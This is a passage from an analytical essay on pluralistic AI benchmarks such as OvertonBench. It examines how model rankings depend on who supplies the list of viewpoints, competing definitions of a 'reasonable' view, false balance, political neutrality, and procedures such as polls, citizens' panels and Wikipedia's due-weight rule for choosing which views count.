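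The researchers then replaced the human ratings for one model with the judge's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and recalculated the ranking. They repeated this for each model. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the original, which the researchers present as evidence that the judge closely reproduces human results.

This test is easy to pass because seven of the eight scores still come from humans each time. If the replaced model were ranked at random, the average correlation would still be about 0.84, only slightly below the reported 0.88.

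Replacing all the human scores at once gives a very different result. The paper prints both scores for each model:

| Model | Human score | Place | Predicted score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 1 | 0.299 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 2 | 0.262 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.289 | 3 | 0.226 | 6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 4 | 0.292 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 5 | 0.197 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 6 | 0.254 | 5 |
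| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 7 | 0.329 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 8 | 0.224 | 7 |

The rank correlation between the human and predicted scores is only about 0.26. This figure is calculated from the published scores, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report it. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude, which moves from seventh to first. The correlation among the other seven models is about 0.68.

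The 0.88 measures how well the judge can place one new model when people have already rated the others, while the 0.26 measures how well it can rank all eight without human scores. The second is closer to what researchers would need if they used the judge to compare models against a new list. Eight models are too few to estimate either figure precisely, but the 0.88 is not good evidence that the judge can be used alone.

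The judge's scores also didn't reproduce o4-mini's significant lead on the political questions, though they did put DeepSeek V3 significantly below average. The researchers didn't run the judge on the PRISM questions because of the cost, so they couldn't check whether its scores would show the same reversal.

They suggest a more modest use, in which developers use the judge to make a shortlist and then ask people to rate the models on it. The judge's top four included three of the human top four, compared with an average of two by chance. That seems useful if the shortlist is long enough. The judge's top six included five of the human top six, compared with 4.5 by chance.

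Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the judge to score three models that weren't in their survey. Among 11 models, Grok 4 ranked second with a score of 0.348, GPT-5.1 ranked third with 0.327, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked last with 0.188. The judge overestimated Claude's score by 0.103, and an error half that size would be enough to drop GPT-5.1 from third to sixth.

### The same systems on two lists

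The closest thing to a direct comparison of lists comes from *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. It gives scores for the same 11 systems on OP-V2, whose lists language models wrote, and on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from participants. These are some of their places:

| System | OP-V2 | OvertonBench (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on OP-V2 | 1 | 2 |
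| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on OP-V2 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several perspectives | 5= | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, told to give several perspectives | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, told to give several perspectives | 11 | 5 |

The rank correlation across all 11 systems is about 0.50, again by arithmetic. The four systems that the researchers trained towards the OP-V2 lists ranked in the top four when scored against those lists. But leaving them out raises the correlation only to about 0.52, so their training doesn't explain most of the disagreement between the rankings.

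A different system scores best on each of the two benchmarks. This doesn't show that the source of the viewpoints caused the difference, because the benchmarks also use different questions and scoring methods (an entailment model for OP-V2, an AI judge for OvertonBench).

Scores can change a lot with the scoring method, even when the list stays the same. On situations with five listed perspectives, the trained Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.6, 43.1 or 71.6 out of 100, depending on which of three entailment models checked its responses. On situations with ten perspectives, all three smaller trained models beat the *Modular Pluralism* system under the main entailment model, but two scored slightly lower than that system under another. The researchers overstate the result when they describe their models' advantage as consistent across these checks.

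These 11 systems also didn't repeat OvertonBench's reversal. Their rankings on the political and PRISM questions correlated at about 0.89, compared with −0.66 for the original eight models. The 11 systems range from a model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, so they may differ enough that their order stays much the same when the questions change. Using a judge instead of human ratings may also have made the two rankings look more alike.

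### The missing experiment

Each comparison so far changed something other than who supplied the viewpoints, or changed several things at once:

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| OvertonBench's political and PRISM questions | Questions and seed statements | Models, pool of participants and clustering method |
| Aspects and perspectives in book reviews | How researchers grouped the reviews | Models, books and human reviews |
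| OP-V2 and OvertonBench | Questions, source of viewpoints and scoring | Systems |

In the book-review study, five models ranked in opposite orders on two lists drawn from the same human reviews. Changing how researchers divide the same material can be enough to reverse a ranking. But that study, OvertonBench and PluralEval each use their own questions or texts, so comparing their scores can't show the effect of drawing the list from a different source.

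To isolate the effect of the list, researchers would need to keep the questions and the models' answers fixed and change only who supplies the list. They could take OvertonBench's 60 questions and get one list of viewpoints from Americans, another from people in Chile, a third from experts and a fourth from a language model. The separate reference sets that Wu and Bodhwani propose for different groups would provide some of these lists.

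Researchers would also have to use the same method to check answers against every list. The members of each OvertonBench cluster wrote their own opinions, but no single statement sums up what they share. Someone would need to write one before an entailment model or a panel could check whether an answer contains the viewpoint. That summary could lose some of what the participants meant, but without it researchers would be comparing scoring methods as well as lists.

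Researchers would also need to know how much the ranking changes by chance. OvertonBench's released data would allow a first test without a new survey. Researchers could randomly split the participants on each question into two halves, form clusters from each half, and rank the models on both lists. If the rankings from two halves of the American sample differed as much as the American and Chilean rankings did, there would be little reason to attribute the latter difference to nationality.

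Each half would have only about 30 people per question, so this test would overstate the uncertainty in a full sample. Adding models would make the test more informative, because most of the original eight score so similarly overall that a few changed viewpoints could reorder them.

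## Can "reasonable" be defined without a contested verdict?

Even if researchers measured exactly how much the rankings depend on the list, they wouldn't know which list contains the reasonable views. They would need a test of reasonableness, and people whose views fail such a test tend to dispute it.

Sorensen and colleagues offer a test that an answer can pass in two ways, through suggestive but inconclusive evidence or through the agreement of significant swaths of the population. Public support and good evidence don't always go together, so there are four cases:

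| | Many people hold it | Few people hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence or arguments | Humans evolved from earlier forms of life | Well-off people must give most of their income to people in extreme poverty |
| Poor evidence or arguments | God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years | Aliens brought the first humans to Earth |

The answer about aliens meets neither the evidence test nor the public support test. Evolution passes, but on a literal reading only through public support, because the evidence for it is conclusive and the evidence test requires inconclusive evidence. On the same reading, a proven answer that few people believe would fall outside the Overton window, which Sorensen and colleagues surely didn't intend.

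The other two answers depend on the word "or". If the definition required both support and evidence, it would exclude them.

### A good argument that few people accept

The view about giving comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent suffering and death whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. This would oblige most people in rich countries to give away far more than they do. Probably few of them believe they must, but philosophers have debated the argument for more than fifty years, and many still take it seriously.

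Whether Singer's view meets the definition depends on what counts as evidence for a moral claim. If only observations count, a moral view could qualify only by being popular, because no observation could show by itself that, for example, people must give their money away.

Using a survey to decide which views are reasonable could exclude well-argued views that few people express, which would be a serious loss. In about 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but he never published it. A survey of his contemporaries would have left out his view, however good his arguments were.

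If arguments also count as evidence, both views can pass. But then somebody has to decide which arguments are good enough, and people may disagree about that as much as about the moral question.

### A popular answer that the evidence contradicts

Creationism raises the opposite problem. Research Co.'s *Canadians and Americans at Odds on Origin of Humans on Earth* (2026) reported that 39 percent of Americans think God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years. In May 2024, Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* put the figure at 37 percent. Either is surely a significant swath of the population, so creationism passes the test even though fossils and genetics contradict it.

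A defender of the definition could argue for keeping human origins out of coverage benchmarks. That would be sensible, but it would depend on the kind of contested verdict that a definition was supposed to avoid. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the window for questions with no single established correct answer, and they count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it. But their definition of the window doesn't exclude the rivals of a verified answer. Someone would have to add that rule and then declare the question settled, and more than a third of Americans would reject that declaration.

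An answer can also count as correct under this definition because an overwhelming majority agrees with it, but majorities can be wrong about facts. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point to surveys in which the typical person in a rich country underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated. If nearly everyone made the same mistake, it would count as the correct answer.

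Even the level of public support is uncertain. In Pew Research Center's 2023–24 survey of religion, only 17 percent of Americans said humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time, according to NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*. A 20 percent support threshold would put creationism on a list based on Gallup's question but not on one based on Pew's.

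The two questions describe slightly different beliefs, and Pew's wording for this option doesn't mention God. The question format also affects the answers. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans’ complicated views on evolution and religion* (2019) describes an experiment in which Pew randomly assigned people to different versions of its question. When a single question let people choose evolution with or without God's help, 18 percent rejected evolution, compared with nearly a third when Pew split the subject into two questions. Whoever writes the survey can therefore unintentionally determine whether creationism counts as reasonable.

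### False balance

If creationism is on the list, a model can improve its coverage through false balance, by presenting creationism as if it were as well supported as evolution. Newspapers often did something similar with climate change in the 1990s, when they gave a few sceptics about as much space as the scientists who disagreed with them. Even if every quotation in such an article was accurate, readers could conclude that experts were evenly divided.

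Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating each answer's support or certainty. This remedy is harder to apply to creationism, because many Americans believe it but the scientific evidence contradicts it. A chatbot that reports only that 39 percent of Americans are creationists may make the belief seem more credible, so it would also need to explain the conflict with the evidence.

But some benchmarks could penalise this more accurate answer. OvertonBench counts a view as covered when the people who hold it feel represented, and a creationist might not feel represented by a paragraph explaining why she is wrong. A judge that only checks whether the answer describes creationism would give the model credit for the same paragraph. So if a refuted belief is on the list, asking its holders for ratings encourages models to soften their criticism of it.

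Poole-Dayan and colleagues avoid most such cases by choosing questions that depend on values rather than factual recall. But many political disputes involve both values and facts. Someone may oppose a carbon tax because she thinks it is unfair to rural drivers, because she thinks the climate isn't changing, or both. A benchmark that groups people by their position on the tax would treat the reasonable objection and the refuted belief as the same viewpoint.

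### Counting supporters

Researchers could define "reasonable" by public support alone, regardless of evidence. They would then describe what people accept, as Joseph Overton did with policies, without claiming that any of it is true.

The best argument for this approach is that it doesn't require researchers to judge anyone's beliefs. It also prepares people for the disagreements they will actually meet. The education researchers Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy similarly think students should practise debating politically live issues in school, even if some of the positions are irrational. In the Research Co. poll, 51 percent of Americans favoured teaching creationism in their state's schools and 32 percent opposed it, so anyone who wants to take part in that debate needs to know what the other side believes.

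The usual objection to defining "reasonable" by popularity is that many people can hold an unreasonable view. If 20 percent of a country denied the Holocaust, a benchmark with a 20 percent threshold would require a model to present the denial as a reasonable answer.

Counting supporters also requires deciding which public to ask and when. Only 20 percent of Canadians are creationists in the Research Co. poll, so a 25 percent threshold would put creationism on an American list but not a Canadian one. In Gallup's surveys, support among Americans fell from 47 percent in 1999 to 37 percent in 2024. A 40 percent threshold would have classified creationism as reasonable in 1999 but not in 2024, though scientists had rejected it long before 1999.

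Some widely held moral views create the same problem. Kazeev and Phan cite an estimate that about 30 percent of adults worldwide believe physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. They argue that a model must either accommodate this view or override it, with no neutral option. That claim is slightly too strong for Overton pluralism, because a model can describe a view without acting on it. But a benchmark builder still has to decide whether a model should lose points for omitting the view.

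A benchmark could avoid calling these views reasonable by changing its name to "Coverage of common opinions among American adults". A creationist and a biologist could agree that this name accurately describes the score. But anyone who says that a good model should score highly is again making a judgement about which views are reasonable.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* asks people whether they approve of an answer, rather than whether a view is reasonable. Stray, Yang and their co-researchers showed 7,434 Americans AI answers on 20 contested issues. To define a neutral answer, they first discard any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

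Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average, and people approved of them almost as much as answers that took their own side. This is encouraging because it shows that opponents can often agree on what a fair answer looks like.

But the researchers restricted the study to value questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They had good reason, because an answer about human origins shouldn't become less accurate to win creationists' approval. The restriction also meant that someone had to decide which disputes were factual before anyone could use the approval ratings.

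### Views that are contrary to reason

Philosophers of education have argued for decades about a very similar problem: how teachers should decide which questions to present as open and which as settled. Robert Dearden proposed that an issue is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Philosophers now call this the epistemic criterion.

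Michael Hand gave the best-known defence of the epistemic criterion in 2008. He argues that schools should above all teach students to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads them about how strong the reasons for the answer are. If a question is settled, the teacher should try to persuade students of the answer, which Hand calls directive teaching. If it is open, the teacher should present the opposing views without favouring one.

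A coverage benchmark that used this rule would exclude creationism no matter how many people believe it, and could include Singer's view even if almost nobody holds it. In principle, the rule would also fix the problem of mixed questions, because the researchers could remove bad factual claims and keep objections about fairness.

Other philosophers have objected to parts of the rule:

- Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, ask for more flexibility and defend "soft-directive" teaching, in which, roughly, a teacher favours one answer but leaves students room to disagree.
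- *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), a reply to Hand by Trevor Cooling, belongs to a dispute over whether this should be the only test of whether an issue is controversial.
- Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps the criterion for what he calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it.

Hand surveyed the objections again in *Revisited*, an essay for the 75th anniversary of the journal *Educational Theory*, and still defends his position.

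Soft-directive teaching seems the most useful of these ideas for a chatbot. It would let a model describe creationism fully and still explain that the evidence is against it. The philosopher Emily Robertson similarly treats disputes between experts and the public as a separate class of controversy, according to notes on her work on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog. A benchmark could likewise label views such as creationism separately and require models to mention them without presenting the scientific question as open.

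The harder problem is deciding what is contrary to reason. Nearly all biologists would agree on which views of human origins are, but there is no such agreement about answers to OvertonBench's question "Do you believe in God?" Some philosophers think the arguments for God's existence are good, others think they all fail, and others think a person can reasonably believe without any argument. A researcher who included both "yes" and "no" as reasonable answers would be taking a position in this dispute, since a strict atheist might say that only "no" is reasonable.

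Moral questions are harder still. Hand has argued that schools should teach as settled that homosexuality is morally acceptable, because he thinks the arguments against it fail. He may well be right, but surveys that Kazeev and Phan cite found that majorities across much of the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa reject homosexuality. A benchmark that followed Hand would exclude the most common view in many countries, for a reason that the people who hold that view would dispute.

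### Rawls on reasonable citizens

The American political philosopher John Rawls used "reasonable" in a sense that depends on neither popularity nor evidence. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he assumed that free people will always disagree about religion, morality and how to live. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on Rawls's idea of a person, explains that he was asking how people who remain deeply divided can still share a just and stable society.

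Rawls thought that a reasonable citizen proposes fair terms of cooperation and keeps to them as long as others do. She also accepts that sincere, intelligent people can reach different conclusions, because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgement. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, people can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and their experiences shape how they assess the evidence and weigh the considerations.

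In the car-free streets dispute, a shop owner and a cyclist may agree that trade and safety both matter, and still disagree about how much trade to risk for a safer street. Both are reasonable if each recognises that the other could be thinking clearly and each will accept a fair decision. The residents who want to slash tyres are unreasonable because they would impose their view on drivers by force.

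Whether someone is reasonable in this sense doesn't depend on evidence alone. Many creationists are willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree. But Rawls also thought that citizens have a "duty of civility" to justify their use of political power by appealing to principles others can share rather than to their own religion. Someone who wants schools to teach creationism because the Bible is true would violate this duty, while someone who argues that parents should have more say over the curriculum might not.

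The three criteria can therefore give quite different verdicts on the same view:

| View | Support | Evidence | Civic reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| God created humans within the last 10,000 years | In (39% of Americans) | Out | In, if its holders don't impose it on others |
| Well-off people must give away most of their income | Out | In, if arguments count as evidence | In, on the same condition |
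| Children need physical punishment | In (about 30% of adults worldwide) | Probably out | Disputed |
| People should slash the tyres of cars on car-free streets | Out (2% of the imaginary city) | Disputed | Out |

Rawls's criterion is the only one of the three that excludes the tyre-slashers for the reason most people would give. But it relies on moral commitments, mainly that citizens are free and equal and that fair cooperation should limit what anyone does in the name of their beliefs. Someone who believes the state must enforce God's law rejects these commitments. She would call the criterion biased against her, and she would be right that it isn't neutral.

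Rawls's account also fits a benchmark awkwardly. He was mainly describing citizens and their broad outlooks, whereas a benchmark lists answers to particular questions. He was also concerned with the coercive power of the state, and a chatbot that omits a view doesn't coerce anyone. A developer could accept his account for laws and still wonder whether it should decide what a chatbot says about car-free streets.

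### Who is qualified to say who is reasonable?

Rawls and his followers hold that political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens can accept. The philosopher David Estlund asked in 1998 whether all reasonable citizens can accept this principle itself. They can if "reasonable" is defined to include accepting it, but then other groups can define "reasonable" to include accepting their own principles.

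Suppose a cycling club declares that a street policy is legitimate only if every member of the club can accept it. Every member agrees with this rule, so the rule meets its own standard. A motorists' association could adopt a matching rule that also meets its own standard. Consistency can't show which group, if either, should have a veto. Estlund concluded that political liberals must claim that their principle is true, not merely that reasonable people accept it.

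If they don't build acceptance of the principle into the meaning of "reasonable", the principle may instead fail its own test. Steven Wall, another philosopher, argued in 2002 that some people who seem reasonable reject it. Tillson (2023) presents a related dilemma about schools in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, arguing that this kind of liberalism either has absurd consequences or has to undermine itself to avoid them.

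A benchmark runs into the same difficulty if its builders let reasonable people decide which answers are reasonable. A panel could remove unreasonable views, but someone would first have to exclude unreasonable panellists. Tyre-slashers on the panel would presumably vote to keep their own view. If the builders excluded them as unreasonable, the builders would have decided against that view before the panel met.

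In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders judge whether a revision made in a conversation with an AI system is "principled". The paper sketches a window of acceptable judges, in which a revision counts as principled if some reasonable judge would call it principled. This definition still requires a contested verdict, but about which judges are reasonable instead of which revisions are principled.

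More practically, the same paper also suggests reporting scores under several stated standards. A strict standard might accept only peer-reviewed evidence, while a permissive one might also accept lived experience, indigenous knowledge or moral intuition. The gap between the scores would show how much they depend on the standard. A coverage benchmark could do this too, although someone would still have to choose the standards.

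### A standard can have reasons without being neutral

Philosophers have answered Estlund's challenge in several ways. Estlund himself claims that the standard is true and defends it. Charles Larmore bases it on respect for persons, which he treats as a moral commitment that doesn't depend on everyone's agreement. Jonathan Quong asks only what people who already accept freedom, equality and fairness could justify to one another, and doesn't try to persuade those who reject all three.

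Each of these answers stops the regress by relying on a commitment that some people reject, but a commitment can be justified without everyone accepting it. For example, a hospital that leaves bloodletting off its list of pneumonia treatments isn't neutral toward people who believe in bloodletting, but it can explain its decision, point to what happens to patients, and change the list if better evidence appears.

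Kazeev and Phan argue, roughly, that AI models should meet a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, they support Overton pluralism for what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, such as growth against conservation. A disagreement counts as such a tradeoff if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and a model could support either side without falling below the minimum.

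They accept the objection that these four requirements come from a particular tradition, but reply that whether each one is met depends on something other than popular opinion. For example, whether a statement is accurate depends on the world, and whether advice is competent depends on what happens when people follow it.

This is convincing for creationism, which makes claims that scientists can check, but less convincing for values. Kazeev and Phan say that their commitments stop a model from endorsing caste segregation, but it isn't clear which of the four requirements does this. A person who wants to marry only within his caste may have made no factual mistake, told no lie and broken no law. Most people who object to caste segregation do so because they believe people are equal, and that belief isn't one of the four requirements. The exclusion seems to depend on a moral judgement, and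 it would be better to add that judgement to the list openly.

They also concede that choosing which outcome to measure can be a value judgement. Someone could assess advice about education by its effect on earnings, independence or civic cohesion, and the advice that does best on one may do badly on another. They leave this choice to the user where possible, and treat it as a legitimate tradeoff where people disagree.

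### Can AI approximate neutrality?

The broadest version of the argument comes from Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and give several reasons why no AI system can achieve it:

- Neutrality itself promotes particular values, such as tolerance and civility.
- A moderate answer is a political position too, so the centre isn't a neutral point.
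- Refusing to take a position can help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully check whether a system is neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hard to know.
- The people and texts that shape a model have biases of their own.

Not all of these points show that neutrality is impossible. It may be possible even if nobody can fully verify it, and engineers might be able to reduce bias in training data. The first point matters most for coverage benchmarks. Presenting many views already assumes that people benefit from hearing them, and someone who thinks false religions endanger souls may disagree.

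Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they describe eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints |
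| Output transparency | The answer carries a label that describes its bias |
| Uniform neutrality | The system treats different users and similar topics alike |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist, and users choose among them |

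Overton pluralism is close to reasonable pluralism, so a coverage benchmark tests only one of the eight approaches that Fisher and colleagues describe. A model that refuses a question would have zero coverage, and one that mirrors the user might cover only one view. Fisher and colleagues say reasonable pluralism gives users the most comprehensive answer, but they warn that answers can become long and misleadingly balanced, and that defining a "reasonable" viewpoint is contentious. They add that Rawls left the term vague on purpose. This is true of his account of reasonable doctrines, though he was more specific about reasonable people.

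Their own experiment illustrates the problem. They tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models, all from 2024 or early 2025, handled different kinds of political question. They wanted direct answers to the questions drawn from 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. Claude presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time, which they counted as a departure from the desired behaviour.

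Fisher and colleagues treated human rights as settled and political opinions as open, and they acknowledge that these choices were subjective. Many people would make the same choices, but a government that rejects one of those rights would not. Another researcher who chose differently might have praised Claude for its pluralism.

Even if no perfectly neutral answer exists, developers can see that one answer is less biased than another. Suppose a chatbot gives supporters of car-free streets four accurate paragraphs and summarises their opponents as people who hate children. Replacing the insult with the opponents' actual reasons would be an improvement, and people on both sides could recognise this without agreeing on how much space each side should get.

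### Is the judgement hidden or arbitrary?

Critics of Overton pluralism may be claiming that its definition of "reasonable" involves a value judgement, that researchers hide this judgement, or that it is arbitrary. These charges need different evidence, and they don't all succeed.

Defining "reasonable" always involves a value judgement. Even a researcher who only counts supporters has to choose which population to count and what threshold to set, and has to believe that models ought to present the views that meet it. Sorensen and colleagues, who proposed Overton pluralism, wrote in 2024 that pluralism may never be completely neutral. Four of them, including Sorensen and Fisher, also worked on the 2025 paper about the impossibility of neutrality.

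Recent critics have not avoided this judgement either. Ratto and colleagues ask for whom an answer is supposed to be reasonable, but their proposal lets a system treat "harmful" or "oppressive" perspectives as risks instead of equal participants, so someone has to decide which perspectives those are. Wu and Bodhwani describe the target as viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible. This is easier to measure because it relies on what people say. Viewpoints can no longer qualify on evidence, but meeting either of the two conditions is enough, so creationism would still qualify.

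Only some results hide the judgement about what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues openly concede that deciding this can involve "subjectivity or arbitrariness". Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe how they chose their questions and participants, and warn that Overton boundaries depend on context. But they also report that models capture "only a fraction of the Overton window", although nobody checked whether the viewpoints in that window were reasonable. A reader who sees only that sentence could easily think the models had omitted views that someone had judged worth including.

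Following Kazeev and Phan's advice to state such limits openly would fix much of this problem. Benchmark developers could publish their standard beside the scores, including which public they surveyed and which kinds of view they excluded. Critics could still dispute the standard, but they would know which choices it involved.

The charge of arbitrariness fails as a general objection, because an exclusion is arbitrary only when nobody can give a good reason for it. There are good reasons to exclude a call for violence or to mark creationism as contradicted by the evidence. Other people can examine those reasons, and some of them would change if the facts did. A creationist's disagreement doesn't make the decision arbitrary.

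Many of the cut-offs are arbitrary. Nobody has a good reason why 20 percent support should make a view reasonable when 17 percent doesn't, yet this difference could decide whether creationism is on an American list of reasonable views. The minimum size of a viewpoint cluster is similarly arbitrary. Researchers can defend having some threshold but not the exact number, so a result that depends on the exact number deserves little confidence.

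Good reasons for excluding a view from a benchmark may also not satisfy the people who hold it. A creationist could understand why researchers left her view off the list and still object that nobody asked her. Her objection would be to the procedure more than to the definition of "reasonable".

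## Can a fair procedure replace a definition?

Instead of defining "reasonable", benchmark builders can choose a process that people on different sides can accept, use it to decide which views go on the list, and publish both the process and the result. A creationist who objects that nobody asked her might accept a list without her view if she thought the people who drew it up had treated her fairly.

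The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a similar proposal for AI in general. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) summarises his argument that developers should look for principles that "are widely held to be fair", rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. The process for finding these principles should give nobody an arbitrary advantage. People who disagree with the principles may then still be happy with the result.

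### Asking people about views they reject

The simplest procedure is what Sorensen and colleagues call "additional polling for reasonableness". Researchers collect candidate views in a survey, then ask people whether each view is reasonable, including the ones they reject. None of the coverage benchmarks seems to have tried this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants only whether they agreed with a statement.

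The poll should probably count only the answers of people who reject a view. Suppose half of all residents must call a view reasonable, and everyone who holds a view calls it reasonable. A view with 40 percent support then needs only 17 percent of the other residents to call it reasonable, while a view with 2 percent support needs 49 percent of them. Counting only opponents' answers would hold both views to the same threshold.

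But opponents may not judge a view generously. Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons. A poll that only names a view might therefore mostly measure this assumption. Showing people the reasons before they vote would help, as the paper's title suggests. Someone who reads only "keep the kerbs" may dismiss it, but could easily change her mind once she hears why blind residents want them.

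People may also hesitate to call an opposing view reasonable in front of their allies. *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine*, which reports six studies with 2,421 participants, found that people generally like political allies who try to understand the other side, but would like them more if they didn't seem to validate "illegitimate views". A secret ballot would reduce this pressure.

It's less clear what to do about people who understand "reasonable" differently. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) reports a survey of experts and others on whether it can be reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same data. Someone who thinks the data support only one reasonable conclusion may reject every rival view, however fair she tries to be. In the survey, astrophysicists were inclined to revise their views when other experts disagreed, while climate scientists weren't. The climate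 scientists answered only about climate science, and the paper suggests that they might be more permissive about less politicised subjects. Polled experts could therefore be strictest on the questions where people disagree most.

### A panel drawn by lot

A panel gives people more time and information than a poll. Organisers invite a random sample of the population, and the members they select learn about a topic, discuss it and make joint recommendations. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes such panels for decisions about data, a citizens' assembly has about 100 members who deliberate for about 20 days. A citizens' council often has 15 members and lasts a day or two.

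For a benchmark, the panel would hear the case for each candidate view and vote on whether to list it. This would be slow. An assembly with 20 days for all 60 OvertonBench questions would have to settle three a day, with several viewpoints on each. Assemblies can also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and Collective Decisions*.

A small panel would be cheaper but would often include no one from a small minority. If 2 percent of residents are blind, a random panel of 15 has a 74 percent chance of including no blind member, compared with 13 percent for a panel of 100. Organisers could invite blind residents to speak to the panel, but the organisers would then be choosing whose testimony it hears.

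Collective Constitutional AI, a large public process in AI, had a similar aim, but its participants didn't meet or deliberate. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them in Polis, the software whose clustering method OvertonBench adapted.

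The researchers made many of the decisions that shaped the result:

- They screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.
- They supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which drew on the constitution that Anthropic already used.
- They removed statements they considered duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275.
- They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.

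Huang and colleagues call these decisions subjective. The public still influenced the new constitution, since only about half of its concepts overlapped with those in Anthropic's. A model trained on the new constitution performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social bias on a standard test. But the researchers did not evaluate whether participants whose statements were left out considered the process fair.

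*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it disagreed with them. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this problem through their ranking method. They divided participants into two opinion groups and multiplied the two groups' estimated rates of agreement with each statement:

Group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

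If 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.67, which is below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A large group therefore can't impose a principle that the smaller group mostly rejects, though the result still applies to dissenters within each group.

This ranking suits rules that everyone must share, but would be a bad way to build an Overton window. If 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other want more car-free streets, the view scores 0.09 and drops out because people disagree about it. Benchmark designers could instead ask both groups whether the view is reasonable. If 90 percent of its supporters and 85 percent of its opponents say yes, it scores 0.77 and goes on the list. But a group that calls every opposing view unreasonable could veto all of them.

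### Wikipedia's rule on due weight

Wikipedia's editors have dealt with a similar problem for more than twenty years. Their policy on neutrality requires an article to include all significant views that reliable sources have published, and to give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. An article may omit the views of a tiny minority unless it is about those views. Anyone can edit most articles, and editors argue over disputed passages on a public discussion page until they reach a rough consensus.

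The policy explicitly rules out considering how common a view is among the public. An article on evolution therefore doesn't have to give creationism more space just because 39 percent of Americans believe it, although a separate article can describe the belief in detail. Singer's view on giving would qualify easily, because philosophers have published a lot about it.

There is some evidence that Wikipedia's editing process reduces bias, though only gradually. The economists Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared Wikipedia articles on American politics with matching articles in *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Wikipedia's were more slanted on average, but the difference shrank as editors made more revisions.

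A benchmark that adopted the rule would take its list from published sources and could weight each view by its prominence in them. This would help with false balance, since a reply would gain little by promoting a view that hardly any reliable source supports. But the blind residents' view would qualify only if someone had published it, and in a country with a censored press a common opinion might never appear. The result would also depend on which sources count, since local newspapers may give shopkeepers' complaints about car-free streets far more space than transport journals do.

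### One answer, three lists

Builders who can't agree on a single list could publish several and score each answer against all of them. Suppose a chatbot's answer about car-free streets gives four views: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, try temporary closures, and charge drivers instead. Three groups have each supplied a list:

| Who supplied the list | Views the answer covers | Views it misses | Coverage |
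|---|---|---|---|
| Disability groups | Exemptions | Keep the kerbs; wait for accessible buses | 0.33 |
| Surveyed residents | Broad expansion; exemptions | Leave the streets as they are; reopen them | 0.50 |
| Transport planners | Broad expansion; exemptions; temporary closures; charges | Slow the traffic instead | 0.80 |

The average of 0.54 suggests a mediocre answer. The separate scores show that the answer represents the planners' views well and the disability groups' views badly, and the lists show what to add.

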